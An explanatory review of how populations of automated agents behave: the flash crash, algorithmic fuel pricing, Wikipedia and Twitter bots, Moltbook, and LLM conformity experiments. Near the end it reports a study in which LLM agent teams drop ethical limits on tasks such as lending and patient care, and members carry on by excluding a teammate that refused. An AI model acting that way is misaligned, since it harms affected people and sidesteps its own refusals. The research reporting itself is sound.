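4. From 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, with few other buyers left, high-frequency traders passed contracts rapidly among themselves. They traded over 27,000 but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price dropped another 1.7%, and the waiting buy orders fell to $58 million.
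5. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose.

The selling program in effect treated high volume as a sign of many buyers. But if two algorithms pass the same 100 contracts back and forth ten times, they add 1,000 to the volume without adding a lasting buyer, and a program set to sell 9% of volume sells about 90 more. Each program followed its own rule, and the problem came from how the rules interacted.

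The crisis then moved to individual shares. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved too far, and the people in charge couldn't tell whether the prices on their screens were real. Some firms withdrew completely. Sell orders reached placeholder offers to buy that nobody had expected to use, and some shares sold for a penny. Procter & Gamble fell 36%. In his October speech *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, SEC adviser Berman (2010) wondered why nobody had found $25 million to buy the company's shares when they were down 23%. Most prices had recovered by about 3 pm, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

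How much blame the high-frequency traders deserve is disputed. *The Flash Crash*, a study of the E-Mini's trading records, concludes that they did not cause the crash, because they traded the same way as on the previous three days. Berman reports that 17 high-frequency firms made 40% to 50% of the dollar volume in shares, about the same as on the surrounding days. About half of their orders used up other traders' offers, so on balance they did not add to the supply of willing buyers and sellers. The large sale can't fully explain the crash either, since the mutual fund company sold more than half of its contracts after the price had begun to recover. The review concludes that the algorithms amplified a crash they did not start. Trading behavior that had been harmless the day before made the crash worse, so a regulator who had studied the algorithms only on calm days would have missed the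 danger.

The five-second pause had the best record of any operating rule that afternoon, although the price might have turned anyway. The firms' own pauses did harm because they came at different times. Berman compared them to a stadium where half the crowd stands and half sits, so many people can't see. Regulators responded with a shared rule that stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes.

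Another proposal is to process trades in batches. Exchanges normally handle orders one at a time in order of arrival, which rewards the fastest algorithm. Collecting orders for a short interval and processing them together would remove much of that reward. It would probably also slow the passing of contracts between algorithms, and with it the surge in volume that drove the selling program, but it would not bring in more buyers, who were also lacking.

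### Petrol prices when every station has an algorithm

Since August 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a public database, so that drivers can find the cheapest station. Pricing software can also read the database. Programs that learn from past sales and competitors' prices became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) measured how these programs affected margins, the gap between a station's retail price and the wholesale price.

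No public record showed which stations had bought the software, so the researchers looked for stations whose pricing had changed abruptly in at least two respects within four weeks, such as how often they changed prices and how fast they reacted to a rival. About 20% of stations met this test, according to *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a summary by two of the researchers (Clark and Ershov, 2023). Most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

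Stations that adopt the software may differ from those that don't. An ambitious manager, for example, might buy the software and also find other ways to raise margins. To account for this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, reasoning that head office's support for the software has little to do with any one manager. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15%. The estimate would be biased if brands changed their pricing policy in other ways while they were promoting the software.

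The effect depended on how many competitors a station had and whether they adopted too. A working paper by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, gives the amounts:

| Station or market | Change in average margin |
|---|---|
| Adopter with no competitor in its postcode | No significant change |
| Adopter with competitors in its postcode | +0.9 cents a litre |
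| Two-station market where one adopts | No change |
| Two-station market where both adopt | +3.2 cents a litre (about 38%) |

The working paper identified adopters with a slightly different test and put the average rise in margins at 9%, so the average depends on the method. In the published version, which also covers markets with three stations, margins again rose only where every station had adopted, by almost 40%. In two-station markets where both adopted, prices rose by 4 cents a litre, or €2 on a 50-litre tank.

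Only stations with competitors earned more with the software. If it had merely predicted demand better, stations without competitors should have earned more too, which suggests that it weakened competition. It could do so by matching rivals' price cuts quickly. Suppose two stations each sell 1,000 litres an hour at a margin of 10 cents, earning €100 an hour. If one cuts its price by 2 cents and wins half of the other's customers, it sells 1,500 litres at 8 cents and earns €120 an hour. Once the rival matches the cut, both earn €80. The cut therefore brings in an extra €100 if the rival takes five hours to match it, but less than €2 if the rival takes five minutes, which leaves little reason to cut.

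The data fit this account. Where both stations had adopted the software, each became more likely to respond to a price cut with an immediate cut, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Margins began to rise only about a year after both had adopted it, as if the programs needed time to learn that undercutting is unprofitable. Clark and Ershov note that there is no direct evidence that any fuel brand or software company behaved anticompetitively. Competition law in most countries focuses on communication between rivals, but programs can learn not to undercut each other without communicating. Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators test pricing software in simulated markets before companies use it, and check whether competing stations buy it from the same supplier, which could pass information between them.

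Since 1 April 2026, German fuel stations may raise prices only once a day, at noon, but may cut them at any time. Previously a station might change its price more than 20 times a day. In *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?*, Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues (2026) compared the two weeks on either side of the change and found that petrol margins rose by 5 to 6 cents a litre, while diesel margins showed no clear effect. The rise was largest just after the rule began and then weakened. The rule covered every station at once, which left no comparison group, and it started a month after war in Iran had sent fuel prices up sharply.

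The government's first review found steadier prices, with six or seven changes a day, but probably not cheaper fuel, according to Autohaus' *12-Uhr-Regel*. ntv's *Wird die 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen wieder abgeschafft?* (2026) reported that by September the upper house of parliament was discussing the rule's future. The rule applies whether a person or a program sets the price, so it is not a test of algorithms. Its results still suggest that slowing a market down does not guarantee more competition, since predictable prices can make it easier for rivals to avoid undercutting each other.

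### Wikipedia's bots

Bots made about 15% of all Wikipedia edits in 2014 and more than half in some language editions, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Our knowledge of how automated agents interact is rather poor*. The bots repair links, sort articles into categories and undo vandalism.

Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2017), in *Even good bots fight*, studied how often Wikipedia bots undid, or reverted, each other's edits between 2001 and 2010. They found that bots reverted one another over long periods and concluded that "conflict emerges even among benevolent bots", partly because the bots' owners had no formal way to coordinate.

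Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, collected the reverts again, this time up to 2016, and examined what the bots had been doing. One pair of bots supposedly in conflict had worked on old web addresses for the article on relations between Japan and the United States. In 2009 an editor added spaces around a dash in the title, and a bot called Xqbot redirected an old address to the new title. Seven months later, another editor removed the spaces, and DarknessBot redirected the address back. Although the log shows one bot undoing the other's work, both were updating the address to match title changes made by people, and they were running the same code.

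Cases like this were typical. Of 561,936 reverts between bots in the articles of seven language editions, 95.8% involved maintenance of links or redirects. The median revert came 62 days after the original edit, and in 93.9% of cases the first bot never responded. Geiger and Halfaker did find some real edit wars. In the two longest, a pair of bots each reverted the other 41 times on the same article.

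Geiger and Halfaker might have been inclined to defend Wikipedia's bots, since both were long-standing contributors and had worked for the foundation that runs the site, but they published their data and code. Their longer study period includes March 2013, when a single bot removed 146,614 redundant contributions by other bots from the English edition in 20 days. This makes the share of routine work look higher than it would in data ending in 2010. Tsvetkova and Yasseri, who both worked on the 2017 study, have largely come to agree with Geiger and Halfaker. In a 2024 review they co-wrote, they accept that these encounters rarely show a conflict of opinion and mostly either are productive maintenance or reflect disagreements between the bots' owners.

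When ClueBot NG, a bot that removes vandalism from Wikipedia within moments, unexpectedly stopped working, researchers could see how much the site depended on it. The review reports that the site eventually caught up, though more slowly than usual, because vandalism was also being removed by people using semi-automatic tools, people editing in ordinary browsers, and scripts that check pages in bulk. In the flash crash, by contrast, the trading firms that could have filled the gap left by others withdrew at about the same time, for much the same reasons. Wikipedia also had more time, because a vandalised article can stay wrong for an hour without making other articles wrong, whereas a falling price sets off more sales within seconds.

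Wikipedia's rules make its bots easy to identify and stop. The English edition has had a Bot Approvals Group since about 2004. A bot's owner must describe a specific task and get approval before the bot edits articles, and must respond when other editors complain. Bots normally have their own accounts, which the site marks as bots, and any administrator can block one that malfunctions. The group approved the clean-up bot within two days of its owner's application. Geiger and Halfaker suggest that the typical time between an edit and its revert may have grown longer partly because better rules of this kind led to fewer bots fighting. The removal of outdated links would also have lengthened this time, and their data can't separate the two explanations.

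The system still has drawbacks. Anti-vandalism bots sometimes revert a newcomer's first contribution, and some newcomers don't know whether they are dealing with a person.

### Bots on Twitter

Twitter, now called X, had no comparable system for covert bots, so researchers have had to estimate how many there were. Estimates in the 2024 review range from 9% to 15% of users. Detection is hard because a covert bot can look like a hacked account, or like a person who posts with the help of software. Even an apparently good detector can produce a misleading estimate. If 100 of 1,000 accounts are bots, a detector that catches 90% of the bots but also flags 10% of the people will flag 90 bots and 90 people. This suggests a bot share of 18% when the real one is 10%.

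Bots were poorly connected to the rest of the network. In an analysis of activity around a political event, 76% of interactions were between people, 19% were bots contacting people and only 3% were people contacting bots. Bots mostly reposted other accounts' messages and attracted fewer followers than people did. Judged by direct contact alone, they would seem to have had little influence.

Bots seem to have had mostly indirect influence. If several hundred bots repost a message, Twitter's recommendation system may treat it as popular and show it to more people, who then share it. Bots also replied to and mentioned influential users soon after a doubtful story appeared, and a single repost by one of those users could reach far more people than the bots could. In simulations, accounts that push an opinion gently can spread it further than assertive ones, because they don't drive their followers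 away.

The 2024 review concludes that bots increased polarisation, citing studies of the 2016 American election, the Brexit referendum and the 2017 Catalan independence referendum. It also reports that bots linked to true and false news equally, while people preferred the false stories, which makes people ultimately responsible for the spread of false news. Both findings can be true if bots start many stories circulating and people choose which ones to spread further.

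Whether bots changed anyone's vote is much harder to establish, because researchers can count reposts but can't observe how the same referendum would have gone without bots. Bot activity rises around controversial events, so bots may be responding to a heated debate rather than causing it. The simulations in which a few stubborn bots swing an election show that this is possible, but their results depend on assumptions about how readily people change their minds.

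Twitter responded mainly by deleting bots in large numbers, and how well this works depends on how well it can detect them. Disclosure laws also depend on detection, because the owners of propaganda accounts have good reason to ignore the laws.

Reddit also has covert bots and no effective way to keep them out, but the review finds less political misinformation and polarisation there. It attributes this to Reddit's separate communities, which volunteers moderate heavily. Many moderators use a bot called Automod, whose rules they can read and change. Automod does dull tasks for them but doesn't always reduce their work, because they have to keep updating it and respond to users it has banned by mistake.

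### Moltbook

Most of the evidence about Twitter concerns bots that reposted messages or followed simple scripts. An LLM can write its own posts and replies, and Moltbook gave researchers a large public record of accounts that run on LLMs. The site copies Reddit's format, with posts, comments, votes and topic communities. Only AI agents are supposed to take part, but people can watch. Meta bought the site in March 2026.

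*OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) cites figures from Moltbook's homepage of 2.8 million agents, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments. At least 1.3 million or so of those agents had therefore never posted. The number of registered agents is a poor measure of the active population, which may be far smaller.

*The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites studies that found a few accounts and posts attract most of the activity on Moltbook, as on human forums. It also cites one in which the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes, a much more unequal distribution than researchers usually find in human communities.

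Resemblance to a human forum is weak evidence that the agents are socialising, because an LLM trained on a great deal of forum text can produce similar text without responding much to the other participants. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) offers two interpretations of its results. The interaction may be largely a "thin simulacrum" of human behaviour without sustained exchange, or agents may have social behaviour that looks very different from human conversation. To choose between them, researchers would need to know whether an agent changes its behaviour because of particular agents it has met.

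They would also need to know how much people were steering the agents. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes Moltbook as a society with no human users in the interaction loop. This is true of the site's design, since agents post through an interface built for programs. But many of the agents are people's personal assistants or coding tools, and they often write about "my human". An owner can give an agent a personality or tell it what to argue for. A person could also use an agent's access key to submit their own post, and the site would receive it in the same way.

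*Form Without Function* (2026) cites a report by the security company Wiz about an exposed Moltbook database containing millions of keys. The report's title says "any human can control" the site. Anyone who obtained an agent's key could have posted in its name. Moltbook's posts are therefore a mixture of what agents wrote unprompted, what owners told them to write and possibly what people wrote themselves. Readers can't tell the proportions from the posts alone, so an apparent convention among agents might have started with a few owners who had the same idea.

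Moltbook registers its agents but lets them choose whether to link to a human operator. Wikipedia's registration, by contrast, ties a bot to a stated task and to an owner who must respond to complaints. If an account is identified only by a key, other members have nobody to complain to.

### Registration and variety

Wikipedia has openly registered bots and varied tools, and it has managed its machines better than the other systems have. The table compares all five on open registration and variety of tools.

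| System | Who knows which members are machines? | How alike are the machines? |
|---|---|---|
| Trading | Regulators, from trading records | They react alike to the same news |
| Petrol stations | The companies; researchers have to infer it | Unknown, since the suppliers are not public |
| Wikipedia | Everyone, for approved bots | Varied tools, although some bots share code |
| Twitter | Nobody reliably | Many owners and designs, often with similar tactics |
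| Moltbook | Every account is nominally an agent, but people can post through one | Not clear from public posts |

The pattern rests on a single stable case, Wikipedia, which differs from the others in many ways besides its rules. Its editors share a goal, nobody earns money by running a faster bot, and anyone can reverse a bad edit. By contrast, petrol stations gain from higher prices, and propagandists want disruption. Causation might also run the other way, because a community that already works well is more likely to agree on rules for its bots and enforce them.

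Variety doesn't always matter, even within Wikipedia. Several redirect bots run identical code, which does no harm because any of them can do the job and the first to arrive finishes it. Similar behaviour did harm in the flash crash for the same reason as in the two-road game. Fast traders all needed buyers at the same moment, and there were too few.

The closest thing to causal evidence in these cases comes from sudden changes, such as the ClueBot NG outage, the five-second pause and the start of the noon rule, but each happened once and without a comparison group. Wikipedia offers a better opportunity because dozens of its language editions have their own bot policies. Researchers could compare how edit wars changed in editions that tightened their rules with how they changed over the same period in editions that did not.

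## If every agent is aligned, is the population safe?

The programs in the flash crash did what their owners had built them to do, and the market fell anyway. In *Agentic Microphysics*, Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026) argue that populations of aligned AI agents could fail in a similar way. Most safety tests examine how one model answers a request. In a population, agents see each other's outputs, so the result also depends on which agents see which outputs, in what order, and how much each agent remembers. A test that leaves out these factors can't show that the population is safe.

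Aligned agents could produce a bad result in two ways. First, actions that are each harmless may add up to harm, as in the two-road jam. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) calls this a "system-level alignment failure". In it, four LLM agents play electricity users who have a surplus by day and a shortage at night. They overuse a shared energy reserve, although the conditions would have let them sustain it. Second, agents may conform to the group and act differently than they would alone. For example, an agent that would never start a false rumour may pass one on because several others have.

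### Fifty agents and two opinions

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, worked out when conformity can hold a group in a position it would not otherwise take. They grouped 50 agents built on the same model and gave each agent one of two opposing opinions, such as "renewable energy" or "fossil fuels". At each step, the software picked an agent at random, showed it the opinions of the other 49 and made it choose which of the two to support. The agent had no memory of earlier steps and was not shown its own current opinion.

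Call the opinions A and B. The balance of opinion, *m*, is the number of agents supporting A minus the number supporting B, divided by the size of the group. It is 1 if everyone supports A, 0 if the group is evenly split and −1 if everyone supports B. De Marzo and colleagues measured how often an agent chose A at different values of *m*. For almost every model and pair of opinions, the probability fitted the formula

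*P*(*m*) = ½{tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)] + 1}.

The function tanh follows an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, so *P* rises from near 0 to near 1 as support for A grows. *β* is the strength of the majority's influence. If *β* is 0, the agent is equally likely to choose A or B whatever the others think, and if it is large, even a small majority makes the agent's choice almost certain. *h* is the agent's own leaning, which is positive if it favours A. An agent with a leaning of 0.1 is undecided when 55% of the group supports B, and one with a leaning of 0.4 is undecided when 70% does.

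Physicists use the same formula for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the others and with any outside magnetic field. They already knew that a magnet can stay magnetised in the direction opposite to the field, and the same mathematics applies to the agents.

### When a group gets stuck

Suppose *β* is 2 and all the agents lean towards A. The formula gives the chance that the next agent will choose B anyway:

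| Share of the group supporting B | Chance of choosing B, leaning of 0.1 | Chance of choosing B, leaning of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 17% |
| 60% | 60% | 31% |
| 80% | 88% | 69% |
| 96% | 96% | 89% |
| 100% | 97% | 92% |

B gains support whenever the chance of choosing it is higher than its current share. With a leaning of 0.1, if support for B starts well above 60%, it climbs to about 96% and stays there, even though every member leans toward A. With a leaning of 0.4, B loses support from any starting point, even when everyone starts out supporting it, and the group ends up supporting A.

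To find the largest leaning that a majority can trap, note that the group stays where it is, on average, when

*m* = tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)].

On a graph, the left side is a straight line with a slope of 1 and the right side is an S-shaped curve. A group can get stuck on B if the curve crosses the line on B's side, where *m* is negative. A stronger leaning towards A lifts the curve there until it only touches the line, and after that they no longer meet. Where they touch, they have the same slope. The curve's slope at that point is *β*(1 − *m*²), so

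*β*(1 − *m*²) = 1, which gives *m* = −√(1 − 1/*β*).

This requires *β* to be above 1, so agents that follow the majority only weakly can't be trapped. Putting this value of *m* back into the first equation and solving for *h* gives the critical leaning:

*h*_c = √(1 − 1/*β*) − artanh(√(1 − 1/*β*))/*β*,

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. When *β* is 2, this is about 0.707 − 0.881/2, or 0.27. A leaning of 0.1 is below that and one of 0.4 is above it, as in the table. When *β* is 4, the critical leaning is about 0.54, so a majority could trap both.

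De Marzo and colleagues estimated *β* and *h* for nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, most of them political and a few trivial, such as pizza and pasta. A group could get stuck on over 60% of the pairs with Google's Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. They tested the formula on 20 random pairs for each model, in groups that started with 95% of agents on the side they leaned against. The groups mostly stayed there or returned as the formula predicted.

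One pair was "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Groups of Gemma agents that started evenly split always settled on self-identification. When 90% of the agents started on biological sex classification, virtually every group stayed there, and when 80% did, some groups stayed and others switched to self-identification. On energy, Gemma groups returned to renewables from every starting point. Groups built on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B always returned to self-identification on the gender pair.

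Temporary influence can have a lasting effect on a group's opinion. De Marzo and colleagues added agents that never changed their opinion, then removed them. The group kept its new position on the gender pair but returned to its old one on energy. The remaining agents had no memory of the influence, but each agent's answer stayed on the list that the others saw.

The 60% and 30% figures do not measure how often groups go wrong, because a group that starts evenly split usually drifts towards its own leaning. Something has to put a large majority on the other side first.

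### Preferences that appear only in groups

The agents in that experiment could see everyone's opinion. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), agents met in random pairs instead. In the main version, 24 copies of one model each chose from ten letters. Both agents in a pair gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw a record of its last five encounters but wasn't told about a larger group.

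Groups built on each of the four models tested settled on one letter, and so did groups of up to 200 agents. Every letter was equally good, but some won much more often than others, even when individual agents had shown no preference. To find out why, Flint Ashery and colleagues reduced the choice to two letters, Q and M, and followed the early decisions of Llama 3.1 70B. It chose M 50.8% of the time in its first encounter, which did not differ significantly from an even split. It chose M 48.7% of the time in the second encounter and 56.3% in the third.

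The bias came from how the model responded to its record of past plays, so a test of its first choice would not have detected it. After playing M and then Q and failing to match both times, an agent went back to M 85% of the time, but when the order was reversed, it went back to Q only 45% of the time. As agents met more partners who favoured M, M became more likely to produce a match.

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) extended the game to four models and eleven word pairs, many of them socially loaded. Groups sometimes strengthened the agents' individual preference, sometimes reversed it and sometimes created one where there was none. When the words were "straight" and "gay", for example, a single Llama agent preferred "straight", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". For "her" and "his", individual agents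 had nearly the same preferences across the four models, but groups built on Alibaba's Qwen and Microsoft's Phi settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his". The words were only labels in a matching game, so these results don't show that a group had acquired an attitude.

Larger groups were also more predictable. In one case, the share of GPT-4o groups that settled on the favoured word rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and 100% as the groups grew. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to around 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A developer who tested ten agents might see a mixture of outcomes and then find that a population of 10,000 always produced the same one.

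Critics doubt that the agents are inventing conventions. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, described the game to a range of models and asked them about it. Most models' answers identified it as a coordination game and gave repetition as the best move after a match, and many predicted that the players would converge. The agents may therefore be reproducing what their training data contains about such games.

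Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that an agent that recognises the game still can't tell which letter will win, because every letter earns the same reward. The models they questioned also responded as if they were playing one opponent, and if every pair had kept the first letter it matched on, different pairs would have settled on different letters. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned an established letter for another without outside pressure, which a memorised script about reaching agreement would not predict. The criticism weakens comparisons with how people form conventions. It matters less for safety, because an unexpected group preference is a problem whether it comes from interaction or from training data.

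### Misaligned with what?

De Marzo and colleagues use "collective misalignment" for a group that departs from the position it would reach from an even split. They did not compare either position with human values. People disagree about which outcome is worse on the gender pair, and a group that settles on pasta against its leaning harms nobody. The same mechanism could also do good if a majority kept agents with a harmful leaning in a better position. The result points to a safety problem only if the agents' leaning was the right one.

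The experiment also shows less about "individually aligned" agents than the phrase suggests. De Marzo and colleagues estimated each leaning from how agents responded to groups and did not ask agents for their opinions before they saw any others. Flint and colleagues' reversals show that an agent's leaning alone can differ from its leaning in a group.

The setup probably made conformity look stronger than it would be in many real uses. Apart from the instructions, the prompt contained only the other agents' opinions. Agents couldn't abstain, give reasons or see their own earlier answers, and the models that could reason step by step did so minimally or not at all. De Marzo and colleagues tried five wordings of the prompt and got the same S-shaped curve each time, but *β* and *h* changed enough that some pairs could move into or out of the trapping region. The 60% and 30% figures are therefore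 specific to one prompt.

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of the missing standard by using a written one. It compares single agents with teams built on the same model, in 12 tasks where business goals conflict with ethics. Ten tasks ask for consulting proposals and draw on conduct that American federal agencies had taken action against. In one, a regional bank wants more customers and higher profits, goals that a real lender had pursued with discriminatory loans. The other two ask for software. A news recommender could gain views by promoting false stories, and a hospital system could save money by leaving patients with sepsis untreated.

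A language model graded the proposals against Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published account of how its models should behave. The researchers scored the software on the share of false stories it recommended or sepsis cases it missed. On average, teams did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on ethics. For Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on a seven-point ethics scale. Part of this gap arose because a single agent could refuse the task, but when one member of a team refused, the others stopped emailing it and carried on. Without refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points, and human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams also found a gap. Shen and colleagues attribute the gap largely to the division of labour, because an agent working on a narrow part of a task tends to drop the ethical limits on the whole.

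This is better evidence of a safety problem than the opinion experiments, because the standard doesn't depend on the group. But Shen and colleagues chose tasks in which ethics and profit conflict, so their results show that the gap can be large but not how common it is. They also studied teams with assigned roles and a common goal, which resemble a company more than the loose populations on a social network.

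### Do better models conform less?

De Marzo and colleagues expect the problem to get worse, because more capable models tend to follow the majority more closely. They compared a larger and a smaller model in each of three families. The larger one usually had the higher *β*, but the difference was large in only one family.

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, found the opposite. They adapted Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose songs after seeing how often others had downloaded them. In each group, 720 agents took turns. Each agent saw how many recommendations every song already had, chose four of 48 new songs by title, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. The researchers ran eight groups with the songs in random order and eight with the most recommended songs first, and compared them with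 1,440 agents that saw no counts. They repeated this for 13 models.

In every model's groups, the recommendations drifted away from those of independent agents. The drift was smaller for models that scored higher on a general index of ability, especially when popular songs came first (rank correlation −0.85). Models that reasoned before answering also drifted less than most of the others. Reasoning may explain much of the disagreement with De Marzo and colleagues, whose models reasoned little or not at all. The tasks also differ, since agents can judge a song by its lyrics as well as its popularity.

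Better models did not reliably correct their mistakes, however. In 15 of the 16 groups in the original experiment, the popularity of songs moved closer to people's independent tastes during the second half. The groups of agents showed no consistent movement in either direction. On average, the agents' choices also drifted about four times as far as people's when popular songs came first, though GPT-5 came close to the human level, and about nine times as far when the order was random. The comparison is rough, because the people listened to different songs and could sample as many as they liked.

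It is also unclear whether large groups are safer. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), an earlier paper by members of De Marzo's team, found that agents stop reaching agreement once a group passes a critical size, which depends on the model. The 2026 work measured three models in groups of 20 to 500. As groups grew, the pull of the majority held steady or strengthened, while the agents' own leaning tended to weaken. A stronger pull and a weaker leaning would each make a large group easier to trap.

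### What a test of one agent can reveal

Researchers could, however, often predict the group results in these experiments from the behavior of single agents. De Marzo and colleagues got *β* and *h* by asking one agent at a time about a group described to it, then used them to predict where groups would get stuck. Flint and colleagues recorded how likely a model was to choose each word given every possible record of five encounters, then simulated populations from those probabilities. Control theorists had predicted the smoothing on the circular track in much the same way.

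Predicting how a population of agents will behave requires an accurate description of the situation each agent faces. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) simulated networks of 1,000 agents that decided whether to share a political post after learning how many of the accounts they followed had shared it. An agent almost never shared a post that 2 of the 10 accounts it followed had shared. When the proportion was the same but the numbers were 20 of 100, it shared the post between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. Predictions based only on the proportion were often wrong about how many early sharers a post needed to spread widely, but they closely matched the full simulations once they included the number of accounts each agent followed.

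Whether aligning each agent makes the population safe depends partly on what "aligned" means. If it means passing tests in which no other agents appear, the experiments show that it guarantees little. If it means behaving well in every situation, including when a large majority disagrees, then an agent that gives up a good position under pressure was never aligned. Under this second definition, conformity is no longer a counterexample, but the two-road jam and the drained reserve still are, because each agent's choice would look harmless when examined alone. Finding those failures requires modeling the roads or the reserve as well as the agent.

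The second meaning is also hard to test. With two words and a record of five encounters, an agent can have 1,365 different records, few enough to check every one. With the ten letters of the earlier game, it can have about ten billion.

### What a mixed experiment would have to measure

The only people in any of these groups were the volunteers in the original Music Lab. People could free a stuck group or help to trap it, depending on how strongly they follow a majority. Suppose agents with a *β* of 2 share a group with people whose *β* is 0.5, and everyone has a leaning of 0.1 towards A. If everyone gives each member's opinion equal weight, the formula implies that the group can get stuck on B only when agents make up at least about 65% of it, so a group that is half agents always returns to A. The figures for people are invented, and a mixed experiment would first need to measure the real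 ones.

One *β* for people and one for agents would probably not be enough. People cooperate less with partners they believe to be machines, so they may also give less weight to a machine's opinion, and agents may treat people's opinions differently from those of other agents. An experimenter would have to measure how strongly each group follows its own members and the other group, with and without labels identifying the agents.

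The groups would also need to start from different positions. Gaubert and colleagues had people and agents rewrite statements about red meat, and started their grids with a nearly even split, such as 14 statements to 11. That design can show whether opinions converge, but not whether a large initial majority would keep a group from moving the way it leans. Testing this would take several groups at each of several proportions of agents, with some groups starting with nearly everyone on the wrong side.

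The question members are asked also matters. Gaubert and colleagues asked people and agents to pick the statement their group would most likely agree with. When they instead asked agents in all-AI grids for their own opinion, final polarisation rose from 0.36 to 0.57. If people and agents in a mixed group answered different questions, their answers could differ for that reason alone.

The experimenter would need a standard from outside the group to call a result misaligned. For some questions, that standard is the correct answer. For others, each person could state a considered view in private before the game and again some time after the agents had left. These statements would separate people who had changed their minds from those who had only gone along, as some seem to have done in the picture-description game when most of their partners were agents. Pierucci and colleagues would then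 check the laboratory result against records from real platforms. On a site like Moltbook, they would first need to find out which posts people had written or dictated.

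## How should an agent be designed and tested for a population already full of AI?

If a population of aligned agents can still go wrong, developers have to design and test each agent for the people and machines it will meet. Much of the design advice comes from Tsvetkova and colleagues, who recommend training agents separately to interact with people and with machines, keeping them varied, and building negative feedback and modularity into the systems they join. The evidence for these recommendations is uneven.

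### What supports the design advice

The case for separate training is that an agent that has learned only from people may misjudge machines, and vice versa. Tsvetkova and colleagues cite a bargaining experiment in which people acted against their own financial interest to avoid dealing with an AI system, behaviour that an algorithm trained on all-human markets would not predict. They also cite a 2023 newspaper report of 20 driverless cars causing gridlock in Austin, Texas. They attribute the gridlock to the cars' training on human driving, while the company blamed pedestrian traffic. Neither source compares separately trained agents with any others.

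*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) provides better evidence. The researchers built a simple game based on Overcooked, in which players cook together in a shared kitchen. Agents that had practised with copies of themselves did very well together. When their partner was a program that mimicked human play, they did significantly worse than agents that had practised with that program. Practice with human-like partners therefore helps, but an agent trained separately for people and machines must also recognise which of them it has met, and that is hard in a population with covert agents.

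Designing agents to copy people failed in Takko, Monsivais and colleagues (2021), *Human-agent coordination in a group formation game*. Thirty players, in three teams of ten, occupied positions in a network. For 15 rounds, they swapped places with neighbours to gather their team into one connected cluster. A team earned 5 points when its cluster reached six members, 7 more at nine, and 4 for each other team that reached nine, for a maximum of 20.

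All four games with only human players reached the maximum. Nine games with 15 people and 15 covert bots did worse on average than those games and than 100 simulated games with only bots. The bots' choices imitated those of people in an earlier experiment, but those people had earned rewards for the combined progress of all three teams. The bots kept moving to try to form complete clusters and broke up smaller ones that were already earning points.

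Takko and colleagues suggest this mismatch as one reason for the poor results. The order of play could be another, since the same volunteers played the all-human games before the mixed ones in a four-hour session. The experiment shows that behaviour copied from people can fail when the incentives change, but not that imitation is always a mistake.

The advice to keep agents varied has more support, including the two-road game, where similar agents crowded onto the same road. Some simple ways to make agents differ did not work there. When Ezaki and colleagues raised the setting that controls the randomness of the model's output from 0.7 to 1.0, all five groups that received the warning still got stuck, and the average trip was only 2.5 minutes shorter. Showing each agent the full history of its own trips, which differs from agent to agent, did not free the groups either.

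Members who differ too much, however, can hinder one another. The best pattern of links between members depends on the task too, according to *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*. Densely connected groups do well on easy problems because a good solution spreads quickly, while sparser groups do better on hard problems because members keep exploring instead of settling on the first decent answer.

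Negative feedback pushes a system back when it drifts, as a thermostat does. The selling program in the flash crash did the opposite, selling faster as trading volume rose. Modularity means dividing a network into parts with few links between them, so that trouble in one part is less likely to spread. Tsvetkova and colleagues cite research comparing banks with ecosystems, which suggests that dense, uniform networks can fail all at once. They also cite experiments on forecasting and general knowledge. In one, pooling the conclusions of a few separate debates gave better answers than a large crowd did. This is evidence that modular groups can reason well, but the experiment did not test whether they can survive a failure of their machines.

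Feedback also helps only if agents act on it. In the two-road game, adding the previous day's travel times to the warning cut the average trip from 95 to 86 minutes, but two of the five groups still got stuck.

### Why agents trained with copies fail with strangers

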